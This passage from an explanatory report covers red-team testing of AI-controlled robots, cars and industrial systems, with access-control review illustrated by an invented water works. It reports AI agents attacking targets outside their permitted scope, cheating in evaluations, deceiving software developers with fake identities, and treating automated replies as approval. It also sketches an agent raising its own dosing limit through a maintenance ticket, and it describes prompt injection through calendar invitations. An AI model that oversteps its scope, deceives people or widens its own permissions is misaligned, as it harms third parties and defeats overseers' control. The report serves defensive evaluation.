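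A robot can fail its task without doing what the attacker wanted. Han and colleagues designed the patches to make the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still, so they also measured how often it did so. The robot's movements matched the chosen action in 25.0 per cent of steps with no patch, 67.3 per cent with a patch under black-box access, and 82.0 per cent with a patch under white-box access. This measure is closer to the usual meaning of attack success, because it distinguishes an attacker who can freeze the arm on demand from one who only makes it clumsy. It also needs a baseline, since a robot stands still some of the time anyway.

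Simple ways of cleaning the image did little to stop the attack. After heavy compression, OpenVLA still failed in 90 per cent of runs, and adding random noise to the image helped even less.

For the real-robot test, the researchers printed a patch and put it in view of a Franka arm whose task was to place a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is decent evidence that the patch caused the behaviour and that it can still work when printed and seen by a real camera under real lighting. But the test covered only one arm doing one task, and the study gives no success rate, so an owner can't tell from it how often the attack would work on a physical robot.

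### From research models to commercial cars

Attackers rarely have the weights of a commercial product, but they can tune a patch on a public model and hope that it also fools the product, which researchers call a transfer attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on four car models from leading brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a speed limit. They used two public models for tuning and did three drives for each of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign that the car supports.

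Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in every run. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between research models. For one of the two successful attacks, the original paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9 per cent, which underestimated the attack's success on that car and overestimated it on the others.

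Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to cars storing the signs they detect. They showed signs to stationary cars for as little as one second, hid them for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still reported the sign. Most laboratory studies score an attack by the average share of video frames in which it succeeds during the approach. If a car stores signs, one detection is enough, so an attack that hides a real sign must work during the entire approach, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once.

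The approach can be divided into *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, with *p* as the chance that the attack works in any one of them. If the stretches are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is *p*<sup>*m*</sup>, and the chance of creating a false sign at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With *p* at 50 per cent and five stretches, hiding the sign succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and creating a false one about 97 per cent. A frame-by-frame average would score both attacks at 50 per cent. When Wang and colleagues applied a similar correction to one white-box hiding attack on a public model, its success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent.

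Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. One of the four cars showed no sign of it, yet every attack on that car failed too, and the only car the attacks fooled does remember stop signs. Another likely reason is that the cars' recognition models differ from the public ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly understand the causes, because the manufacturers' software is closed. They drove at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons, so the results may not hold at normal speeds or at night.

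Later work supports the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97 per cent success rate on two commercial vehicles, with ten runs per scenario. The researchers used posters that the cars misread as a speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour or a warning about children, although only 21 per cent of survey respondents thought the posters showed a real sign. The attack method was also new, so memory may not account for all the improvement. An attack counted as successful if the sign appeared on the car's display, which does not show that the car would brake.

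Attacks also seem to transfer well between closely related models. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that patches tuned on one driving model had a 100 per cent success rate, by its own measure of hijacking, on two versions of a similar model. All of these models used the same type of network to process images. An owner whose robot runs a lightly modified public model should therefore take white-box results on the public version seriously, even if the modified weights are secret.

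The rest of the vehicle's software can also stop an error from affecting the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made the vision component miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time but could still fail to affect the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were running. This is a good reason to test complete systems, although the surrounding software can also make an error worse, as it does when it stores false signs in memory.

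### What a success or a failure supports

One attack that works reliably is enough to establish that a weakness exists under the stated access and conditions. The manufacturer of the car that missed stop signs has a weakness to repair, whatever the average success rate over all 30 combinations. That average doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who knows which car is coming would choose the attack that worked three times out of three.

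How often such failures would happen in the field depends on how many people try to cause them, what access they have and what the cameras can see at the time. The experiments fix these conditions in advance. π0.5 was unsafe in 95.5 per cent of scenes that researchers had arranged to make it unsafe, so the figure is very weak evidence of its accident rate in an ordinary kitchen.

Failed attacks are even weaker evidence. The patch in Lou and colleagues' comparison had almost no effect, but Han and colleagues' patches, made with far more access and aimed at different models, stopped robots in most runs. A tester who had tried only the first patch could have concluded that patches were harmless. The number of attempts also matters, because an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in about one of eight such series. How much a longer series of failed attacks can rule out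 has to be calculated statistically.

A useful test of the water works' claim about the 4.0 mg/L limit would give the red team only the outsider's access. The team would use a simulated plant and the agent's current version, planting false contamination reports in some runs and harmless reports of similar length in others. It would record how often the agent asked for more chlorine and how often chlorine in the simulated water went above 4.0 mg/L. If the false reports often changed the agent's requests but the water stayed within the limit, the result would support the claim while showing that it depended on the pump's controller and the chlorine sensor.

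## Red-team exercises on industrial networks and complete products

A test of a model ends with an answer, a robot's movement or a sign on a car's display. A whole-system exercise also includes everything else an attacker would meet, from the office network and passwords to the operators' screens, controllers and equipment. It can find weaknesses unrelated to the model, such as a default password on a pump controller. It can also show that ordinary equipment stops an attack that fools the model. Such exercises are expensive, so testers usually do far fewer runs than in a simulated robot kitchen. The result also depends heavily on how the organisers set up the exercise.

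### Setting up an exercise

Organisers first write rules of engagement, which state what the testers may attack, by what means and for how long. Gaps in these rules are especially risky when the attacker is an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a simulated network to attack and live internet access for downloading tools. According to OpenAI, which makes one of the models involved, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI found that agents took unapproved action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. A human tester would probably have understood that permission to download tools didn't extend to attacking strangers. It is safer to enforce the boundary in the network itself, so that the test system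 has no connection to anything outside the scope.

The organisers also choose where the attacker starts. An attacker outside the network has to break in, so the exercise tests the outer defences. One who starts inside, which testers call assumed compromise, can spend all the available time on what an intruder could do next. The starting point has to match the claim. If the invented water works ran an exercise that began with an engineer's password, it would learn a lot about the contractor in its threat model, but little about the outsider who can only plant documents.

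Testing a live plant is the most realistic option, but a mistake could harm customers. A software simulation is safe and easy to repeat, but it includes only the physical effects its builders thought of. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a compromise in which engineers connect a real controller to a simulated process that sends it plausible readings and responds to its commands. At the water works, they would connect a real controller to a simulation of the chlorinated water. The consulting company Booz Allen offers a platform for this kind of testing. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* describes the platform as a mix of emulated and real devices that records the data flowing between them.

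Stop conditions are the events that pause or end an exercise. For a waterworks test with a real pump, they might include the pump running dry, pressure above its limit, or any traffic leaving the test network. The person who watches for these events needs a switch that does not depend on the network under attack.

Organisers should score an exercise by the attack's physical effect. Suppose the testers make ten runs against the water works' test system. They reach the control network in eight, change the chlorine dose in five, and raise chlorine in the simulated water above 4.0 mg/L in one. The attack success rate is 80, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on which of these was the goal, so the organisers must choose the goal beforehand. They also need to measure the chlorine with a sensor that the testers can't reach.

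An AI attacker's own report of success can't replace such a measurement. AISI reports that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 models by their ability to attack an office network. It scored them from network traffic and security logs and ignored their own reports.

Some exercises also assess the defenders. According to SANS, a security training organisation, mostly military teams at Locked Shields, an international exercise in Tallinn, must keep infrastructure running while an adversary is already inside it. A water works could likewise judge its defenders by whether the town still received safe water during the attack.

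### AI attackers in industrial laboratories

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used the model Claude Sonnet 4 to re-create attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. In this kind of exercise, called adversary emulation, defenders repeat a known attack on their own system to see which steps work and which ones their alarms miss. The researchers wrote software that gave the model ready-made tools and let them describe an attack in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that this cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from multiple weeks to three hours.

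When a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, the model switched to another known technique that the researchers hadn't supplied.

The three-hour figure is PNNL's estimate of labour saved; the laboratory did not time a human team on the same task. The figure presumably leaves out the time spent writing the software. It also doesn't measure how often attacks succeeded or what they did to the simulated water. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an interest in the result, although the saving is plausible and the model is now more than a year old.

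Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, which imitates a factory and has hundreds of devices, including industrial controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight of the company's objectives in a study dated 6 October 2026. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protective zones and movement limits, and moved it.

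The operators told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them no engineering documents. In the test of the plant's supervisory software, a model first changed the wrong version of the control-room display. When it saw no effect, it found the version in use and took over the screens. It also found that one gateway was already signed in to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. The model concluded that an intruder there could command the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, notes that the model inferred this ability and that nobody deceived a real operator with false measurements.

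Some defences worked, at least for a while. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models, and security software flagged some of their activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a motor set to local control would not start remotely. The models often found another method, and they mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' normal commands, which any skilled engineer could also use. An owner can act on these findings without deciding how dangerous AI is. The water works could change its default passwords and keep its spare pump on local control, but not the pump that the agent adjusts.

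The exercise is good evidence that these routes existed in a plausible factory network and that current models could find them. It is weaker evidence about how quickly or how often an attack on a working plant would succeed, for several reasons:

- Eight out of eight is a count of objectives. A model may fail several times before it meets one, so the count is not an attack success rate.
- People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). A criminal wouldn't wait for approval and might be faster, but would also lose an expert's chance to veto a mistake.
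- Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the network, and it declined to name the two models it used.

Booz Allen also sells industrial security services, and it promoted a defensive product, Vellox Labs Guile, alongside its ranking of AI attackers. It therefore benefits if customers find the results alarming. That is a good reason for another laboratory to repeat the exercise with named models, though it doesn't make Booz Allen's observations false.

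### AISI's simulated networks

AISI runs its exercises on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its results are easier to interpret because it names the models and counts the attempts. Cooling Tower is the only range below that simulates an industrial system.

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended office network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
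| The Last Ones | Weakly defended office network | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened office network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened office network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
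| Zero Energy | Hardened office network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Claude Mythos Preview first failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Starting some runs inside the industrial section would have tested that ability directly. According to gentic.news, which attributes the figure to AISI, a later version of the model completed the whole range three times in ten, so an owner reassured by the first result would soon have had to reconsider.

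Partial scores help to interpret failed attempts. On The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise that would take a person an estimated 20 hours, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in April. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A model that often fails at step 22 may need only a modest improvement, or a little help from a human attacker, to finish.

Neither The Last Ones nor Cooling Tower had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a network connection but no login credentials, and had to obtain the secret that gave administrator control of a research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, while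 GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An attacker could afford many attempts at those prices.

However, the organisers had misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer defences. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as describing this as an unintended start "from a position of assumed compromise". The 23 successes are therefore evidence of what an intruder already inside the network could do, but they don't establish whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

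Other conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one Windows protection for stored credentials, and there was no security team to respond. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

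Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, but it is relevant to plants whose control networks can be reached from their offices. An intruder with administrator rights on the office network would already have completed the part of the attack that stopped Mythos Preview in April. However, it would be wrong to combine the Zero Energy and Booz Allen results into a probability that an AI could move equipment in a real plant, because the two exercises used different networks, different rules and possibly different models.

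### Attacks outside the permitted scope

In these exercises the model attacked the targets it had been given. In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulation that tested what models do when the permitted attack is not working. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts and recorded whether the model went after targets outside the scope.

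AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that the real target will later install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

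AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity. The test involved no live systems or physical plant. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would if it believed its targets were real. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the released product would attack a supplier, though AISI thinks it possible that the model would attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

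By contrast, OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. The two findings could both be right, because most coding tasks presumably give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI tested the model after the permitted routes had failed. OpenAI's tests are the better guide to how an agent behaves on an ordinary day, but AISI's are more useful to a plant owner who wants to know whether it will work around its limits.

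GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. In a plant, an approval step is useless if silence or a stock reply counts as consent. If the water works' agent asks to exceed 3.0 mg/L and no operator answers, the software should treat the request as refused.

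### Tests of complete products

A commercial product combines a model with accounts, apps, radios and update systems, and a serious weakness may depend on more than one of these parts. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers found two conventional security flaws and at first thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through what it reads. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. If separate teams had tested the software security and the AI security, each could have dismissed the flaws it found.

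ChatGPT Agent controls no machinery, but a similar weakness has had physical effects in a home. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that text planted in calendar invitations could make Google's Gemini assistant operate connected devices, including lights, window shutters and a boiler. The researchers told Google about the problem months before publishing, and Google added defences, including a requirement that users confirm sensitive actions. The demonstration establishes that outside text could control physical equipment through the assistant, but it is poor evidence of how often such attacks would succeed since Google's changes.

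In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robot dogs and humanoids. Someone within radio range could take full control of a robot, and a compromised robot could infect others nearby. The usual tests of robot models, which use printed patches and awkwardly placed objects, would not have revealed this flaw because exploiting it didn't involve deceiving a model. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send out updates. A buyer would need to check that the update had reached each robot and that the attack no longer worked, since a vendor's announcement doesn't establish either.

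### What testers need to report

An owner can use someone else's test result only after checking whether it applies to their own system. The first step is to compare the exact versions of the model, the software around it and the equipment's firmware. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, so a report on "a leading model" could have described either outcome. Booz Allen chose not to name the models it used in the factory test, so readers cannot tell whether the results apply to the models they are concerned about.

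A model's configuration can matter as much as its version. In its ranking of attackers, Booz Allen gave each model a bare computer and no special tools, and Claude Sonnet fell far short of Claude Mythos. When the company added software that supplied tools, memory and feedback, Claude Sonnet performed about as well as Mythos. Safeguards varied too, as a general OpenAI model refused a task that involved stealth while a related model tuned for security work carried it out. Testers therefore need to list the tools, instructions and permissions they used, and say which safeguards were on. A test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, but an owner who wants to know how the product will behave also needs a test with them on.

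Access means the attacker's actual starting position, which can differ from the planned one, as it did with the Zero Energy router. It also includes credentials, documents and any help from people during the run. If the organisers discover an error, they can often still use the result by restating the claim it supports, as AISI did.

Effort includes the number of attempts, time, money and computing allowance. AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, on each attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a failure at 100 million tokens is weak evidence that an attacker who can pay for 200 million would also fail. Testers should also report every run, including those that broke down. Readers of the Zero Energy results can see that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, and can judge whether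 leaving it out matters.

The report should also explain how it scores results, especially how it distinguishes reaching a goal once from reaching it reliably. Four of the 18 models in Booz Allen's ranking reached the final objective, but the company counts only Claude Mythos as able to carry out the full attack.

Publishing all of this could help attackers. Testers can give the owner and vendor the full account and publish a version that omits the working details of the attacks but still describes the test conditions.

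Finally, the report should state what the owner or vendor fixed and whether anyone attacked the fixed version. Suppose the red team at the water works gets the chlorine above 4.0 mg/L by planting a false contamination report, and the supplier responds by blocking that report's wording. Repeating the same attack would show only that the block works on that wording. In a useful retest, the team would reword the false report, place it in other documents and look for a new route with the same access and at least as much effort. The team would also check that the agent still responds to real contamination, because an agent could pass the security test by ignoring every warning.

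AI attackers could help defenders most with retesting. Anthropic notes that repeating an emulated attack after a change lets defenders measure whether the change worked. If PNNL's estimate of three hours holds at other plants, the water works could repeat its known attacks every time the supplier updates the model, which would be impractical if the work took specialists several weeks.

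## Access control review: evidence from permissions

Red-team testers try possible routes to harm to see which ones work. Access reviewers look for such routes in the permission settings, without attacking anything. They can find a dangerous permission before anyone has used it, and they can check every account, whereas a red team usually has time to explore only a few.

### Carrying out a review

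Reviewers begin by listing every identity, meaning anything that can sign in or send a command: staff, contractors, background programs, AI agents, devices and the digital keys they use. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partners from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The guidance recommends a registry of approved agents. Staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents running, and the system should refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. Some agents can start sub-agents, so a list made at installation may soon be incomplete.

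Reviewers next work out each identity's effective rights, meaning what it can do in practice. These include rights inherited from a group or role and rights gained through a shared password. In OT, they also include any action the equipment allows without checking who requested it. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, reports that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. If a pump controller accepts any correctly formatted command, every device that can reach it over the network can operate the pump, regardless of account settings. Reviewers therefore have to read the firewall rules as well as the list of accounts.

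For the invented water works, the result might look like this:

| Identity | Chlorine set-point | Dosing limit | Maintenance tickets | Agent's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Read; write from 1.0 to 3.0 mg/L | Read | Write | None |
| Maintenance service | Read | Read and write | Read | None |
| Duty engineer | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write | None |
| Access administrator | None | None | None | Read and write |

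The dosing limit is the 3.0 mg/L maximum stored in the pump's controller. The maintenance service is a program that carries out routine jobs, such as restarting a pump, when someone files a ticket.

Reviewers then trace what each identity can achieve through tools and other identities, which the table doesn't show directly, and ask which task needs each right. The agent needs to write the set-point, read the limit so that it doesn't request impossible values, and file tickets to report faults such as a dirty sensor. If nobody can name a task that needs a right, the owner should remove that right. Some controllers let the owner set read and write permissions for individual data points, as CISA recommends, so the agent could write the set-point but only read the limit, even though the same device stores both. An older controller may have one password for everything, in which case the owner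 needs a gateway in front of it to filter commands.

Removing access rights can interrupt work that happens only once or twice a year. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells identity software, suggests starting gateways in monitoring-only mode and tightening the rules gradually. Staff could then see which legitimate commands a rule would block before they enforce it.

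The rights kept after the comparison need an end date. If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its term, the credential will stay valid for half that term on average. That is about six months for a credential that lasts a year and 12 hours for the agent's daily credential.

Finally, staff repeat the review after any relevant change, such as a new model version or a new tool. Changes to other identities matter just as much, because a new right for the maintenance service may give the agent a route to the dosing limit even if the agent's own account has not changed.

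### A ticket that raises the dosing limit

According to the table, the agent can't change the dosing limit. It can still do so indirectly, by this path:

agent → maintenance ticket → maintenance service → dosing limit → agent's next set-point → chlorine in the water

Suppose the controller keeps rejecting the agent's request for 3.2 mg/L. The agent files a ticket that describes the rejections as a fault and asks for a limit of 4.5 mg/L. The maintenance service has permission to change the limit and doesn't check who is asking, so it makes the change. The agent then requests 4.5 mg/L, the controller accepts, and the water exceeds 4.0 mg/L. The second chlorine sensor from the threat analysis doesn't prevent this, because both sensors correctly read 4.5 mg/L and so agree.

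Nobody stole a password, and each program used only rights that the owner had given it. The path also undermines the claim that an outsider can't cause an overdose, since a planted document could lead the agent to file the same ticket.

The owner could stop the agent from filing tickets, but would then lose its fault reports. Anyone else who can file a ticket could also still raise the limit. The service could instead check whether the requester has the right to make the change. This would work as long as every ticket carried the original requester's identity. If a reporting program copied the agent's message into a new ticket under its own name, the service would check the program's rights instead of the agent's.

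Removing the maintenance service's right to write the dosing limit closes the path, because no ticket can then raise the limit. The service's routine jobs don't need that right. An engineer would change the limit at the controller, after what CISA calls a management-of-change process. In that process, people responsible for engineering, safety, operations and maintenance examine the proposal, and a manager approves it. Once the right is removed, the reviewers should search for paths again, because a script may be using the engineer's account.

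Asking an engineer to approve each ticket would be a weaker remedy. Someone who approves forty tickets in a shift may not read them all, and an agent may misjudge what counts as approval. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra treated an automated reply as approval.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program like the maintenance service a confused deputy, meaning that someone with fewer rights can get it to misuse its own. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case that gave the problem its name. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory. Users could name a file in which the compiler would save debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file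 as the place to save debugging information, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The user had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had that right only so that it could save statistics. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became dangerous when staff added the permission. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there.

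Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The user must hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without one for the billing file can't supply it, and the compiler uses its separate capability for the statistics file only when it saves statistics. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that this arrangement is fundamentally different from ordinary access control.

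At the water works, the agent would have to attach a capability for anything it asked the maintenance service to change, and it has none for the dosing limit. But capabilities would not help if the service kept its own capability for the limit and used it with whatever number a ticket contained, so the owner would still have to remove that capability from the service.

An AI agent can be a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can use the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work. Language models are especially prone to this confusion because they receive their owner's instructions and an outsider's document as one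 stream of text, whereas Hardy's compiler could have kept two separate lists of files.

### Whether a right can ever leak

The reviewers found the ticket path because they thought of it. They would prefer a procedure that finds every such path, but a theorem from 1976 limits how general that procedure can be.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a person or program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of operations that add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects or objects. In computer science, the safety problem is whether some sequence of commands could ever put a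 particular right into a cell that lacked it. "Safety" here refers to permissions, not physical harm.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible set of commands and starting matrix, whether a right can leak. They used the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights stand for the symbols in the machine's memory, and creating new subjects extends that memory without limit. The right leaks exactly when the machine finishes, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine will finish.

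Despite the theorem, it may be possible to analyse a particular plant's permissions. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li give a small example in which the only command that grants a "read" right requires someone to have that right already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it.

Under the 1976 definition, a right leaks if it enters a matrix cell that lacked it immediately beforehand. Later researchers often asked only about rights that were missing at the start. An owner who has just revoked a right should therefore start the analysis from the matrix after the revocation, because an analysis of the later kind that starts earlier would miss the right's return.

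The original model can represent the ticket path. Harrison and colleagues include a command for indirect reading, and the same form works for writing:

```
command INDIRECT_WRITE(agent, service, limit)
if write in (service, limit) and
   file-ticket in (agent, service)
then
   enter write into (agent, limit)
   delete write from (agent, limit)
end
```

The command gives the agent write access to the limit and immediately revokes it. A reviewer who compared last month's permission matrix with this month's would see no difference, even if the agent had changed the limit in between.

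Several restrictions make the question decidable, meaning that an algorithm always gives a correct answer:

- **One operation per command.** Harrison and colleagues showed that this is enough, but they called such systems "not terribly realistic". A command could not even create a file and make its creator the owner, since that takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li corrected an error in part of the analysis and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case.
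- **A fixed set of rules for passing rights on.** According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.
- **No new subjects or objects.** The number of possible matrices is then finite, so a computer can in principle check them all.

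The last restriction suits a plant, where new equipment and accounts are rare. The water-works table has four identities and four objects. With a read and a write right for each pair, there are 32 possible entries and 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible matrices. Commands in this model test only whether rights are present, so deleting a right never makes a new command possible. Instead of checking each matrix, the reviewers can therefore ignore deletions and apply every command that adds a right until no new rights appear, which takes at most 32 additions. If the agent's right to write the limit hasn't appeared by then, these commands can't produce it.

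Designers therefore have a reason to prevent the agent from creating accounts or sub-agents, and to limit the number of commands that can grant rights. If the task needs sub-agents, they should receive only rights that the parent agent already holds and be unable to obtain others. Reviewers can then treat the whole group as one identity. The answer still depends on an accurate list of commands. If nobody knows that the maintenance service executes tickets, the algorithm will report that the agent cannot change the dosing limit.

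### Rights to withhold from an AI controller

Some rights would let the agent weaken the arrangements that are supposed to contain it. The water works should withhold the following, including any indirect route to them:

- **Its own permissions.** An agent that can edit them has, in effect, every right that the permission system can grant.
- **Its limits.** The 3.0 mg/L maximum is no protection if the agent can raise it.
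- **Its monitor.** The agent must not be able to switch off the second sensor, change the 0.5 mg/L difference that triggers an alarm, or supply the readings that the monitor uses.
- **Its logs.** An agent that can edit or delete records can hide what it did, by accident or otherwise. A separate program should record its actions.
- **Its credentials.** If the agent can renew its daily credential or create another one, the expiry date has no force. The earlier example, in which the agent used the plant's task scheduler to renew its credential, shows that access to a scheduler can amount to this right.

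The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners support most of this list. They tell organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, to set constraints that agents can't override, and to run agents in isolated environments without write access to logs. They also say a person should review any request to delete a log. In one example from the guidance, an update agent can write anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both.

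The sentence that bans changing privileges also requires delegation to have explicit expiry times and a recorded grant chain, which shows who gave each right to whom. The sentence could be read as allowing an agent to change its own privileges if the change expires and is recorded. An owner should read the ban strictly and apply those conditions only to delegation, because a record of an agent granting itself control of the dosing limit would help investigators but wouldn't protect the town's water.

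### Permissions that outlast their reasons

The guidance also warns about stale permission decisions. Some programs check an agent's rights when it starts and store the result, so they may keep allowing an action after the owner has revoked the right to it. In the guidance's example, an attacker compromises the scheduling component of an agent that answers support requests. The agent then relies on stored decisions, and the attacker gains access to account functions that should have required a check for every request.

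An agent can keep its access after a short-lived credential expires if the system checks the credential only at sign-in. Suppose the water-works agent signs in on Monday with a credential that expires at midnight, but its connection to the pump's controller stays open all week. The agent can keep sending set-points all week. To prevent this, the controller, or a gateway in front of it, must check the credential again for each command or close the connection when the credential expires. A reviewer can test this by revoking a credential on a test system and trying to send another command over the same connection.

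The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and just-in-time credentials, issued only when needed, for powerful actions. They also want a central service to decide on each request as it arrives, and agents to present fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action. In a plant, checking every request makes the central service a possible point of failure. The water works can tolerate a failure if the controller then refuses the agent and the conventional controller takes over, but not if the failure also locks out the engineer.

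The document groups the risks of agents into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, and recommends starting with little autonomy and expanding it gradually. It is mainly about agents built on language models in ordinary IT systems, and it says to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Setting a town's chlorine dose is hard to call low-risk, so the invented water works would depart from the guidance even if it followed every recommendation about credentials, and it would need to justify that departure separately.

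### Zero trust in operational technology

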